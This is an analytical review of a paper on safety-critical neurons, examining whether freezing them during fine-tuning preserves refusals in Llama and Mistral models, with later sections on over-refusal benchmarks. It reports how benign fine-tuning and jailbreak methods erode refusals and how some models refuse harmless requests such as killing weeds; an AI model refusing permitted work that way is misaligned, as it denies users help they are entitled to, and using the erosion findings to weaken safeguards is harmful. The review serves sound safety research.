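| Group before | Safety-critical after | Complex after | Utility-critical after | Redundant after | Total before |
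|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Complex | 0.00 | 69.19 | 1.32 | 0.05 | 70.57 |
| Utility-critical | 0.00 | 1.12 | 12.14 | 0.01 | 13.27 |
| Redundant | 0.00 | 7.44 | 0.05 | 7.38 | 14.86 |
| Total after | 0.45 | 78.60 | 13.51 | 7.44 | 100 |

About two thirds of the safety-critical neurons became complex, so they now counted as important for both safety and utility. The share that became utility-critical was zero to two decimal places. The paper's main text, however, says that fine-tuning converts a significant number of both safety-critical and complex neurons into utility-critical ones. Only complex neurons did this in any number, and nearly as many utility-critical neurons became complex. On their project page, Li and Kim say that safety-critical neurons tend to be "repurposed for utility tasks", which is accurate if "repurposed" includes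 neurons that gain a second function and keep the first.

The paper's separate figures for the attention modules are all multiples of 1/1,024. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer, so Li and Kim evidently counted each head as one neuron. Only four heads were safety-critical. After fine-tuning, three of them had become complex and one utility-critical, a change too small to affect the overall percentages. With heads counted this way, the safety-critical 1.3% is about 4,600 neurons, rather than the 6,300 given earlier, which counted every attention channel separately.

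A neuron can become complex just because its utility score rises, so it may still support refusals as much as before. Li and Kim define safety-critical and complex neurons as the ones that contribute to safety. The combined share of these two groups grew from 71.9% to 79.1% because half of the redundant neurons became complex. About 98% of the neurons that started in the two groups were still in one of them afterwards.

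The scores therefore show that fine-tuning made the neurons less specialised, but they are weak evidence that refusals failed because the neurons stopped contributing to safety. A comparison with fine-tuning that leaves refusals intact would help, since the scores might change in the same way.

### What Li and Kim froze

A frozen neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, so it responds to the same input patterns as before and affects the module's output in the same way. But its input comes from earlier parts of the model, which fine-tuning may have changed, so it can still behave differently on the same request.

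Li and Kim tried two versions of the freeze. The narrow one covers all the safety-critical neurons and the "top 6%" of the complex ones, presumably those with the highest safety scores relative to their utility scores. The 6% appears to be a share of all the model's neurons, because elsewhere in the paper they add a percentage of this kind to the 1.3% that are safety-critical to get the total. If so, the narrow freeze covers about 7.3% of the model's neurons, and more than four fifths of those are complex, although Li mentions freezing only the safety-critical ones in the NC State release.

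The broad freeze covers all the safety-critical and complex neurons, or about 72% of the neurons in Llama-2. It includes 990 of the 1,024 attention heads. Because a head has far more weights than a feed-forward neuron, the frozen share of the weights in the model's layers is higher, at roughly 80%. Only the utility-critical and redundant neurons are still trained on the new task.

### How much safety the freezing preserved

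The first table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, with success judged by keywords. "Mistral" refers to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Narrow freeze | Broad freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 0.19% | 5.30% | 2.96% | 2.10% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 0.19% | 11.92% | 3.65% | 2.88% |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 0.19% | 5.38% | 1.92% | 1.73% |
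| Llama-3 | Alpaca | 1.54% | 14.24% | 11.20% | 10.95% |
| Llama-3 | Dolly | 1.54% | 61.15% | 51.38% | 40.58% |
| Mistral | Alpaca | 15.19% | 89.61% | 74.04% | 72.15% |
| Mistral | GSM8K | 15.19% | 97.31% | 72.31% | 66.34% |

In Llama-2 fine-tuned on Dolly, the narrow freeze prevented about 70% of the rise in attack success, and the broad freeze prevented 77%. The number of successful prompts out of 520 fell from about 62 to 19 and 15, respectively, which is too large a drop to be chance.

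In the other two models, freezing helped but left most of the damage. Llama-3 still failed on about half of the harmful prompts when trained on Dolly with the narrow freeze. Li and Kim attribute the Mistral results to its weak safety training, and Llama Guard did classify 40% of Mistral's answers to AdvBench as unsafe even before fine-tuning. On Alpaca, freezing lowered Mistral's attack success rate from 87% to 73% by Llama Guard's count, a relative reduction of 16%. Li and Kim claim a relative reduction of 30%, but that figure applies only to the increase caused by fine-tuning.

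Llama-3 began almost as safe as Llama-2, so weak safety training can't explain its result. Li and Kim speculate that Llama-3 tries to infer the intent behind a harmful request and so makes more mistakes. If they are right, the method protects a simple tendency to refuse better than it protects judgements about the user's intent, and newer models rely more on such judgements.

The HEx-PHI results are a better test because Li and Kim did not use HEx-PHI prompts to find the neurons. The results are attack success rates, measured with Llama Guard.

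| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Narrow freeze | Broad freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 2.42% | 18.40% | 12.12% | 7.88% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 2.42% | 25.00% | 15.00% | 13.94% |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 2.42% | 17.88% | 11.52% | 9.68% |
| Llama-3 | Alpaca | 5.75% | 33.94% | 30.70% | 30.30% |
| Llama-3 | Dolly | 5.75% | 60.00% | 51.80% | 42.12% |
| Mistral | Alpaca | 45.45% | 80.00% | 70.01% | 67.81% |
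| Mistral | GSM8K | 45.45% | 93.94% | 89.39% | 80.31% |

On HEx-PHI, the narrow freeze prevented about 40% of the damage to Llama-2, compared with 46% to 71% on AdvBench. The GPT-4 judge gave similar results. After training on Dolly, it gave the worst grade to 18.78% of answers without freezing, 10.6% with the narrow freeze and 9% with the broad one. The release's statement that freezing lets a model "retain the safety characteristics of the original model" is too strong even for Llama-2, which still gave unsafe answers about six times as often after training on Dolly with freezing as it did before.

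Li and Kim also tested the fine-tuned Llama-2 against three automated jailbreaking methods, using 120 data points from the HarmBench benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning made all three more successful, and freezing reduced their success in every case. The most effective method succeeded on a third of requests before fine-tuning, 63% after ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly and 43% with the narrow freeze. Freezing can only preserve a model's existing resistance, and Llama-2 did not have much against that method.

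### Why freezing most of a model was not enough

The broad freeze left little of the model free to change, but attack success still rose after fine-tuning. If the groups had the same sizes as in the pruning tests, it froze about 87% of the neurons in Llama-3. Li and Kim also froze the first 12 of its 32 layers. Training the remaining neurons on Dolly raised attack success on AdvBench from 1.54% to 40.58%. In Mistral, the broad freeze covered about 85% of the neurons, and attack success on Alpaca rose from 15% to 72%.

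According to the scores, the neurons that remained trainable had little to do with refusals. (Li and Kim trained the rest of the model as usual, so some weights outside the two modules may also have changed.) Evidently, training can undo refusals without changing the neurons that refusals depend on. All the neurons in a layer add to the same hidden state, so retrained neurons can push the model towards answering and outweigh an unchanged push towards refusal. They can also change the input to frozen neurons in later layers.

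This weakens the argument that freezing these neurons will preserve refusals because pruning them removes refusals. A model can also lose its refusals while those neurons stay intact, for example if fine-tuning strengthens other neurons that promote compliance.

### How many neurons are worth freezing

Li and Kim froze all the safety-critical neurons in Llama-2 and varied the number of frozen complex neurons. Safety improved as they froze more of them, but levelled off once the share of frozen complex neurons passed 9%. The effect was small, with attack success on AdvBench staying between roughly 3% and 4% as that share rose from 0% to 12%.

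They do not say which fine-tuning data they used here, but ordinary fine-tuning had produced 5.3% on Alpaca and 11.92% on Dolly, so most of the benefit seems to have been present with few or no complex neurons frozen. This could mean that freezing the 1.3% of neurons that are safety-critical produces most of the benefit, which would be the best evidence in the paper for the method. Something else about the training with freezing, such as its length, could also have accounted for much of the benefit.

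Another experiment supports the levelling-off. Freezing 28.1% of Llama-2 before training it on Alpaca resulted in attack success rates of 2.30% on AdvBench and 8.18% on HEx-PHI. The broad freeze, which covers more than twice as many neurons, resulted in rates of 2.10% and 7.88%, so a developer would gain little by freezing the additional neurons.

### Whether the frozen model learned as much

A method could preserve refusals by preventing the model from learning anything, so utility matters as much as safety. Li and Kim evaluated two models on ten standard tests. The averages below are calculated from their results.

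| Model and data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca: average of ten tests | 60.0% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca: GSM8K only | 23.0% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3, Dolly: average of ten tests | 69.8% | 69.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3, Dolly: GSM8K only | 75.6% | 66.9% | 68.4% |

Freezing the safety-critical neurons did not visibly harm general ability but did little to protect it, since Llama-3 still lost about seven points in mathematics after training on Dolly.

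However, these tests are poorly suited to measuring what the models learned. Alpaca and Dolly teach a style of answering instructions, while most of the ten tests are multiple choice. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the averages by less than a point, so a model with frozen neurons that learned only half as much would score nearly the same on average. The GSM8K experiments could have shown whether freezing limits learning, because the training data and the test contain the same kind of mathematics problem. But Li and Kim report only how safe the models were after that training, not how many problems they could solve.

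The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning relies on the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the answers in its training data. To make the comparison fair, the models with frozen neurons were trained for twice as many passes over the data, which brought their loss to the same level as in ordinary fine-tuning or lower. But the extra passes show the model answers it has already seen, so some of the improvement may be memorisation. The loss on examples the model had never seen would be a fairer measure.

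### Other ways of choosing what to freeze

Li and Kim compared their selection method with two others on Llama-2. Yiran Zhao and colleagues (2025) choose the neurons whose removal most changes a layer's output on harmful requests, leaving out any that also matter for Wikipedia text. SafeLayer finds a block of neighbouring layers to freeze, which in this model is layers 6 to 14. The table gives attack success, measured by keywords on AdvBench and by Llama Guard on HEx-PHI.

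| What was frozen | Share frozen | Alpaca: AdvBench | Alpaca: HEx-PHI | GSM8K: AdvBench | GSM8K: HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 5.30% | 18.40% | 5.38% | 17.88% |
| Yiran Zhao's neurons | 0.4% | 5.19% | 13.33% | 3.85% | 15.75% |
| Yiran Zhao's neurons, enlarged set | 6.3% | 4.42% | 12.42% | 2.88% | 12.42% |
| Li and Kim's neurons | 7.3% | 2.96% | 12.12% | 1.92% | 11.52% |
| SafeLayer's layers | 28.1% | 3.85% | 12.12% | 2.50% | 11.82% |
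| Li and Kim's neurons | 28.1% | 2.30% | 8.18% | 1.73% | 10.30% |

Among selections of similar size, Li and Kim's did best in every column, and their 7.3% did at least as well as SafeLayer's 28.1%. They attribute the advantage over Yiran Zhao's method to its aim of finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks safety, whereas they take the largest set they can remove without much loss of utility. Removing a small set may be enough to break refusals, but freezing only that set may leave many other ways for fine-tuning to break them.

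That argument is reasonable, but the differences are small. After training on Alpaca, the unsafe share on HEx-PHI was 12.12% with Li and Kim's neurons frozen and 12.42% with the enlarged rival set frozen, a difference of one answer out of 330. Li and Kim also froze slightly more of the model. On AdvBench the gap is about eight prompts out of 520, which could also be chance. The best evidence of a real advantage is that Li and Kim's selection did better on all four safety measures for both datasets, though the measures are not independent because they come from the same fine-tuned models.

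Llama Guard judged 2.69% of the model's AdvBench answers unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca. The rate was higher with both versions of Yiran Zhao's method (4.23% and 3.46%) and with SafeLayer (3.46%). Either freezing parts of the model made it less safe, or these differences of four to eight prompts are within the normal variation between training runs.

Variation between runs is a common problem in this field. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run each experiment only once, with fixed settings, because computation is expensive. Li and Kim report no repeated runs for the freezing experiments, so their large effects on Llama-2 are much more trustworthy than their rankings of similar methods.

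### The comparison with LoRA

To show that their method does more than leave most of the model unchanged, Li and Kim compared it with LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning, which train a small number of extra weights. All three damaged Llama-2's safety more than ordinary fine-tuning did. After the models were trained on Alpaca, GPT-4 gave its worst grade to 25.2% of answers with LoRA, 26.4% with LLaMA-Adapter and 24.8% with prefix tuning, compared with 16.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.5% with the broad freeze. Li and Kim conclude that the benefit comes mainly from identifying the right neurons.

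LoRA does not test this, because its extra matrices are added to the original ones when the model runs and can change the effective weights of any neuron they apply to, including safety-critical ones. Prefix tuning changes the neurons' inputs. Neither method resembles freezing an arbitrary 7% of the neurons and training the rest.

The settings also differed. Qi and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the LoRA figures for Alpaca, used batches of 16 examples and a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA, but batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002 for ordinary fine-tuning. When they repeated ordinary fine-tuning with batches of 16 and the same learning rate of 0.00002, the worst-grade share rose to 23.6% and the mean grade became 2.18, the same mean as for LoRA. The smaller batches may therefore explain most of LoRA's apparent disadvantage.

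### Problems with the design

The frozen models' doubled training time makes the main comparison harder to interpret. Their better safety would be more impressive if extra training makes models less safe, but the evidence for that is mixed. Qi and colleagues found no consistent increase in damage with more passes, while *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites another study in which harmfulness generally rose. Without an ordinary model trained for the same number of passes, it is unclear how much of the difference came from freezing.

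Before applying the narrow freeze, Li and Kim trained the model for one pass with the broad freeze. They mention this directly after describing their changes for Llama-3, and it is unclear whether they also did it for Llama-2. If they did, the results for freezing 7.3% of the neurons partly reflect training with 72% frozen.

Li and Kim froze Llama-3's first 12 layers in all three conditions, so the Llama-3 results are hard to compare with the Llama-2 results and probably understate the damage that unrestricted fine-tuning would do. The Llama-3 results also provide an unintended test of SafeLayer, whose published safety layers for this model are 6 to 12. Those layers hardly changed, but fine-tuning on Dolly still raised attack success to 61%.

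Some of the baselines seem to come from earlier work. The Alpaca results for ordinary fine-tuning on HEx-PHI, a mean grade of 1.79 with 16.1% of answers given the worst grade, are identical to those of Qi and colleagues, but Li and Kim mark only the LoRA-type results as borrowed. This probably matters little for Alpaca, because the two teams got similar results on AdvBench (5.3% and 5.2%), which suggests that Li and Kim's ordinary fine-tuning did about the same damage. The Dolly baseline is more doubtful because, as noted earlier, it matches a result for a different dataset.

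The paper's most important omission is a control that freezes the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Researchers have run random-neuron controls for related methods. For example, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that training its chosen safety neurons improved safety more than training an equal proportion of random neurons from the same layers. This is evidence that neuron selection can matter, though for training neurons rather than freezing them.

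The closest study of freezing examines layers rather than neurons. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples while freezing either the layers they had linked to refusal or, as a control, the same number of layers elsewhere. With a hundred harmful examples, refusals almost disappeared in both cases, and freezing SafeLayer's published layers did no better than the control. With only a few harmful examples, freezing the refusal-linked layers preserved more refusals than the control did.

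Lee and colleagues also found that results differed between judges. Even with a hundred examples, freezing the layers linked to refusal lowered the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, although the models rarely refused outright. Many of the safer answers contained legal or ethical warnings. Their results suggest that what is frozen can matter when the damage is mild and accidental, as with Alpaca or Dolly. They also suggest that freezing is unlikely to stop someone who deliberately trains a model to be harmful, a case Li and Kim did not test.

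### Whether poor training settings cause the damage

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve safety neurons. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, they argue that much of the damage to safety from fine-tuning on harmless data comes from poorly chosen training settings. They varied the learning rate and batch size, which Qi and colleagues had already linked to the damage. When the learning rate was low, they trained for more passes over the data to check that the models were still learning.

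The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used keywords to judge attack success on AdvBench. The "tuned" model uses the best settings they found.

| Data | Method | Attack success rate | Helpfulness (MT-Bench, 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.46% | 4.98 |
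| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08% | 5.38 |

On Dolly, better settings alone prevented about 70% of the damage, about as much as Li and Kim's narrow freeze did. In one experiment with a low learning rate, extra passes over the data reduced attack success from 15.56% to 8.56% with similar or better helpfulness. Li and Kim's doubled training time might therefore have made their frozen models safer by itself.

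Kim and colleagues acknowledge that finding good tuning settings takes a lot of trial and error. If they chose the best settings using the same prompts on which they report the results, the improvement is somewhat overstated. The tuned model's score on complex but harmless prompts fell from 80.5 to 74.8, so some of its safety may have come from being less willing to help.

Their alternative, weight averaging, keeps a running average of the model's weights during training:

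$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here θ is the weights after training step t, η is the fraction of the old average kept at each step, and the average starts from the original model. With the η of 0.25 that Kim and colleagues recommend, the original weights make up 25% of the average after one step and about 0.1% after five, while fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps. The formula therefore can't preserve the original model's safety for long, although Kim and colleagues say that the average preserves it. Their code may do something different, such as repeatedly returning to the original weights. The measured improvement could be real, but the formula doesn't explain it.

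Their general view also has support that does not depend on averaging. When they added random noise to Llama-2's weights, refusals disappeared while helpfulness declined only slowly. Adding noise does not train the model on a task, so there is no reason to expect it to convert safety neurons into utility neurons. Refusals may be more fragile than other abilities, so that any large enough change to the weights destroys them first. Attacks also tended to succeed more often on models whose weights had moved further from the original.

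One dataset, ORCA, did almost no damage to safety. After training on 15,000 examples from this collection of instructions with detailed answers, Llama-2's attack success rate was 0%, and after 50,000 it was 0.19%. Both models were at least about as helpful as those trained on Dolly or Alpaca. If a model could become more useful only by repurposing safety neurons, training on ORCA should have weakened refusals too. Re-scoring the neurons after training on ORCA would be a good test of Li and Kim's explanation, because if it is right, the neurons should have kept their roles.

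Other results confirm that training settings matter a great deal. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rises consistently once the learning rate exceeds 0.00005, and suggests a lower rate as a simple defence. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on only 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of a Llama 3 instruct model to 75.4%. Li and Kim's Llama-3, with its first 12 layers frozen, reached about 14% after training on Alpaca. Evidently, results from the same dataset can vary between experiments by far more than the effect of freezing. Li and Kim don't give the learning rate or batch size for their freezing runs, so it is hard to say whether freezing helps when the settings are well chosen or offsets damage caused by poor ones.

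Even so, the fragility explanation has trouble with the narrow freeze. Suppose that fine-tuning changes all the weights by similar amounts. The total distance that the weights move is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so freezing 7.3% of them shortens it to

$$\sqrt{1-0.073}\approx 0.96$$

of its former length. A reduction of 4% could hardly prevent 70% of the damage, as the narrow freeze did for Llama-2 on Dolly, unless those neurons mattered more than most or the longer training helped. Freezing 80% of the weights, as the broad freeze does, would shorten the distance by more than half, so the broad freeze might work largely by limiting change in general.

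Kim and colleagues also found that LoRA reduced the damage, which fits their view that smaller changes are safer. On Dolly, the attack success rate was 3.72% with LoRA and 15.96% with ordinary fine-tuning. Li and Kim reported the opposite, and the disagreement is another reason to doubt that their comparison with LoRA isolates the effect of choosing the right neurons.

A developer could use both approaches together. Li and Kim list the work of Kim and colleagues among related methods but did not run it alongside their own. On Llama-2 with Dolly, the tuned settings gave 4.62% on AdvBench and the narrow freeze gave 3.65%, but these figures come from separate studies with different baselines. Adding freezing to well-tuned training, and comparing it with freezing random neurons, would show how much protection the choice of neurons provides.

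## Training unused neurons to reduce the alignment tax

Freezing protects refusals that a model has already learned. Li and Kim's other technique applies earlier, when developers first align a pretrained model, to keep that training from reducing the model's abilities. They argue that this alignment tax, much like the loss of refusals, occurs because a model acquires new behaviour by taking over neurons that had another function. They add that alignment leaves the least-used neurons mostly idle, so developers could avoid the tax by training those neurons instead.

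### How neurons changed roles during alignment

Li and Kim compared pretrained Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's aligned version. They sorted the chat model's neurons into the usual four groups, but the pretrained model's neurons into only two, utility and redundant, because that model had no safety training. They classified 85.1% of the pretrained model's neurons as utility and 14.9% as redundant.

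Li and Kim describe what happened to these neurons differently in the main text and the appendix. The table shows percentages of all the model's neurons and leaves out changes smaller than 0.2%.

| Role before → after alignment | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant → redundant | 12.06 | 8.88 |
| Redundant → complex | 2.68 | 5.89 |
| Utility → redundant | 2.80 | 5.98 |
| Utility → safety-critical | 1.14 | 1.18 |
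| Utility → utility-critical | 13.27 | 13.27 |
| Utility → complex | 67.88 | 64.67 |

Both columns give the same group sizes, so we can't tell from the totals which is wrong. The appendix figures are probably right, because they match a separate breakdown for the attention and feed-forward modules. The difference matters for Li and Kim's claim that the redundant neurons "remain largely unused" after alignment. About 81% of them stayed redundant according to the main text, but only 60% according to the appendix, where nearly all the others became complex. Half of the redundant neurons also became complex when Li and Kim fine-tuned the chat model on Dolly, so ordinary training does seem to use them.

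Li and Kim also claim that many utility neurons took on a role in safety, but this result comes largely from the sorting. If someone sorted the chat model twice, first into two groups and then into four, with the same boundary for redundant neurons, the first sort would label about 85% of the neurons "utility". The second would relabel 71.9% of all neurons as complex or safety-critical, although no weight had changed. In the real comparison, 65.9% of the neurons (69.0% by the main text's figures) moved from utility to one of those two groups. Relabelling alone would have produced a bigger change, so these figures are not evidence that alignment took neurons away from utility.

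Sorting the pretrained model's neurons into four groups would have been a fairer comparison. A pretrained model can still process the text of a harmful request and a refusal, so Li and Kim could have calculated a safety score for each of its neurons. If most neurons were already complex before alignment, there would be little change to explain.

Even at face value, the figures don't show much loss. Complex neurons count as important for both utility and safety, and about 92% of the original utility neurons were still in a group that matters for utility after alignment. Meta's training also taught Llama-2 to follow instructions and hold conversations, so it is unclear which changes came from safety training. Li and Kim do not compare the two models' accuracy on ordinary tests, so they have not shown that the changes in role came with any loss of ability.

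### Training only the redundant neurons

Several teams working on pruning, including An and colleagues, had found that a pretrained model can do without at least 20% of its weights. Li and Kim proposed using this part of the model as an "alignment budget" to reduce the alignment tax. They tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B. They scored its neurons by the same method as before, using only Alpaca examples unrelated to safety. Then they froze everything except the 20% of neurons with the lowest scores and trained those on Alpaca to follow instructions.

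After this training, a module's output has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{j\in F} a_j(x)\,w_j+\sum_{j\in R} a'_j(x)\,w'_j$$

Here F is the set of frozen neurons, with their original activations a and outgoing weights w. R is the set of redundant neurons, and primes mark values changed by training. For the same input x, the frozen neurons contribute exactly what they did in the pretrained model. Overwriting the redundant neurons loses little, because a low score means their contributions hardly varied.

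This doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its abilities. As in the freezing experiments, training can still change the input to frozen neurons in later layers, and the new contributions can outweigh the old ones.

Whether a neuron is redundant also depends on the text used to score it. A neuron that hardly varies on Alpaca's everyday English instructions may be important for French or computer code, and Li and Kim tested neither after training. The 20% they trained is also more than the 14.9% they classed as redundant in Llama-2-7B. An and colleagues found that removing 20% of LLaMA-7B made it somewhat worse at predicting text, so some of those neurons were probably useful.

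None of Llama-2's attention heads were redundant before or after alignment. If LLaMA-7B is similar, the technique trains only feed-forward neurons. The trained neurons would then hold about 13% of the model's weights, not the 20% that Li and Kim mention.

### What happened to LLaMA-7B

Li and Kim compared the pretrained model with two trained versions, one in which training could change every weight and one in which it could change only the redundant neurons. Scores are percentages, except MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10. The average covers the eight scores above it.

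| Test | Pretrained | All weights trained | Only redundant neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 44.6 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 75.2 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 76.2 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 69.7 | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 75.0 | 79.1 | 76.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 79.2 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 9.24 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
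| MMLU (academic subjects) | 32.2 | 37.8 | 33.7 |
| Average of the eight tests | 57.7 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| MT-Bench, first reply | 1.32 | 2.83 | 3.5 |
| MT-Bench, second reply | 1.02 | 1.47 | 1.5 |

Li and Kim conclude that training the redundant neurons achieved "the same level alignment" as full training without an alignment tax. But full training itself caused hardly any tax. It raised seven of the eight accuracy scores and lowered only the GSM8K score, by 0.44 points. That is about six of the test's 1,319 problems, a difference that could easily be chance.

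The model with restricted training solved about 55 more GSM8K problems than the pretrained one. That difference is too large to be luck in the choice of questions, but only repeated training runs could show whether it is reliable. As in the freezing experiments, Li and Kim gave the restricted model twice as many training passes, which could explain some of the gain.

On MMLU, full training gained 5.6 points and restricted training gained only 1.5. The gap on BoolQ was smaller but in the same direction. Restricting training may therefore prevent improvements as well as losses, and a developer who wanted the best MMLU score would do better with full training.

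The MT-Bench results suggest that the restricted model learned to follow instructions at least as well as the other model, although both scored poorly. As with freezing, Li and Kim did not run a control that trained a random 20% of the neurons. Nor did they test this method against LoRA, which trains few weights without identifying redundant neurons. The experiment shows that a model can learn to follow instructions through a fifth of its neurons, but not that these had to be the least-used ones.

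### Whether the result applies to safety

This experiment was about following instructions, and Li and Kim report no safety score for the resulting model. They say they chose general alignment for simplicity and that the results should hold for safety alignment because it is a subset. But in their introduction, they write that treating safety alignment as a subset of general alignment "has obscured its distinct challenges".

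The argument's conclusion also does not follow from its premises. Suppose that learning to follow instructions raises a model's average accuracy by three points and learning to refuse lowers it by one. General alignment training that included both would raise accuracy by two points, even though the safety training lowered it. An overall gain is therefore weak evidence about the effect of safety training alone, particularly if the training data included few refusals.

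The trained model was probably unsafe. When Li and Kim trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions from LIMA, Llama Guard judged 97.5% of its answers to AdvBench unsafe, compared with 96.9% before training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca without safety examples. They read its answers to 50 malicious instructions and found 44 of the answers unsafe.

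Li and Kim could have tested safety directly by training only the redundant neurons on the ALERT safety examples, then measuring both refusals and accuracy. They had already trained a version of LLaMA-7B on these examples for their probing experiment, and this reduced the unsafe share on AdvBench to 2.3%.

The paper's results from ordinary ALERT training don't show a tax either. Average MT-Bench scores rose by 0.21 to 0.38 points after safety training in all four Llama models. The additional training passes may explain the rise, and MT-Bench does not measure accuracy on standard tests. Still, the paper has no example of safety training alone making a model less capable, which is the problem the remedy is supposed to solve.

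NC State's release announced training techniques with which "the AI becomes safer without significantly affecting performance". Neither main experiment showed this. Li and Kim didn't test whether training redundant neurons made a model safer, and the models in the freezing experiments became less safe, though less so than with ordinary fine-tuning. Later in the release, Kim makes the more modest claim that the technique "helps us address one of those challenges", where the challenges are the alignment tax and the weakness of existing safety training. The freezing results for Llama-2 support that claim better than the redundant-neuron experiment does.

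### A cost that accuracy tests do not measure

Bianchi and colleagues measured the alignment tax more directly. They started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote these as instructions and wrote safe responses, most of which were refusals. They trained LLaMA-7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model's answers much less harmful.

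The safety training hardly changed the model's accuracy. With all 2,000 safety examples instead of none, its score fell from 77.16% to 77.09% on BoolQ, from 79.65% to 79.33% on PIQA, and from 34.8% to 34.6% on OpenBookQA, a science test. ChatGPT also compared the model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model, and chose the model's answers slightly more often after the safety training.

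Bianchi and colleagues got these results with LoRA, training about two million extra weights in the attention modules, or 0.03% of the model's size. Training all of the model's weights might have reduced accuracy more. But their results show that a developer could add refusals to LLaMA-7B with almost no loss of accuracy and without finding its redundant neurons.

Adding safety examples also led to over-refusal, which Bianchi and colleagues call exaggerated safety. They gave the models 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a collection of requests that sound dangerous. Some prompts used words with two meanings, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Others used figures of speech, such as killing time, or described harmless targets, such as weeds in a garden. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of the prompts as if they were unsafe.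 The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless examples that resembled harmful ones.

The accuracy scores could not have shown this. Few questions on standard tests sound dangerous, and on multiple-choice tests researchers usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so it cannot refuse. MT-Bench would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that refused only requests that sound alarming.

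Li and Kim do not report testing either of their techniques for over-refusal. Their safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused every prompt containing the word "kill" would do well on them and could still get high accuracy scores. The results therefore don't show whether the models with frozen neurons stayed better at recognising harm or just more inclined to refuse.

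There is also little reason to expect training redundant neurons to prevent over-refusal. A model that refuses to explain how to kill weeds may still have all the relevant knowledge, and protecting the neurons that hold it does not affect which requests the model refuses. Bianchi and colleagues attribute over-refusal to the training examples, which a developer can change regardless of which neurons are being trained.

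### Over-refusal in current models

Safety tests increasingly measure whether models refuse harmless requests as well as whether they answer harmful ones. *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a safety index covering 56 models. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, giving more weight to the first. The company explains that if the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first.

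One of the index's five tests is a version of OR-Bench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, this benchmark pairs harmless but sensitive prompts that models tend to refuse with prompts they should refuse. The lab's *XSTest* page lists that older test as saturated across 81 models, so it no longer distinguishes well between them. Developers have evidently learned to avoid the kind of mistake Bianchi and colleagues found, at least on familiar prompts.

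The index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model handles ambiguous requests well.

Refusals are uncommon in ordinary use. In tests described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two other open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, refused 2.7% and 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the rates of over-refusal were probably lower. According to the report, Beam was less willing to answer harmless requests about safety-related subjects, but this did not extend to harmless requests in general.

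The cost can be much higher for people who work on sensitive subjects. Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 leading models the same set of biological research prompts, which ranged from benign to "dual-use", meaning that the information could also help someone cause harm. The models' refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. To see how well refusals followed the risk, they used Youden's J, which in this case is

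$$J = P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{risky}) - P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{benign})$$

A model that refuses 90% of risky prompts and 10% of benign ones has a J of 0.8, while one that refuses everything has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. A developer can therefore make a model refuse more without making it better at recognising risk.

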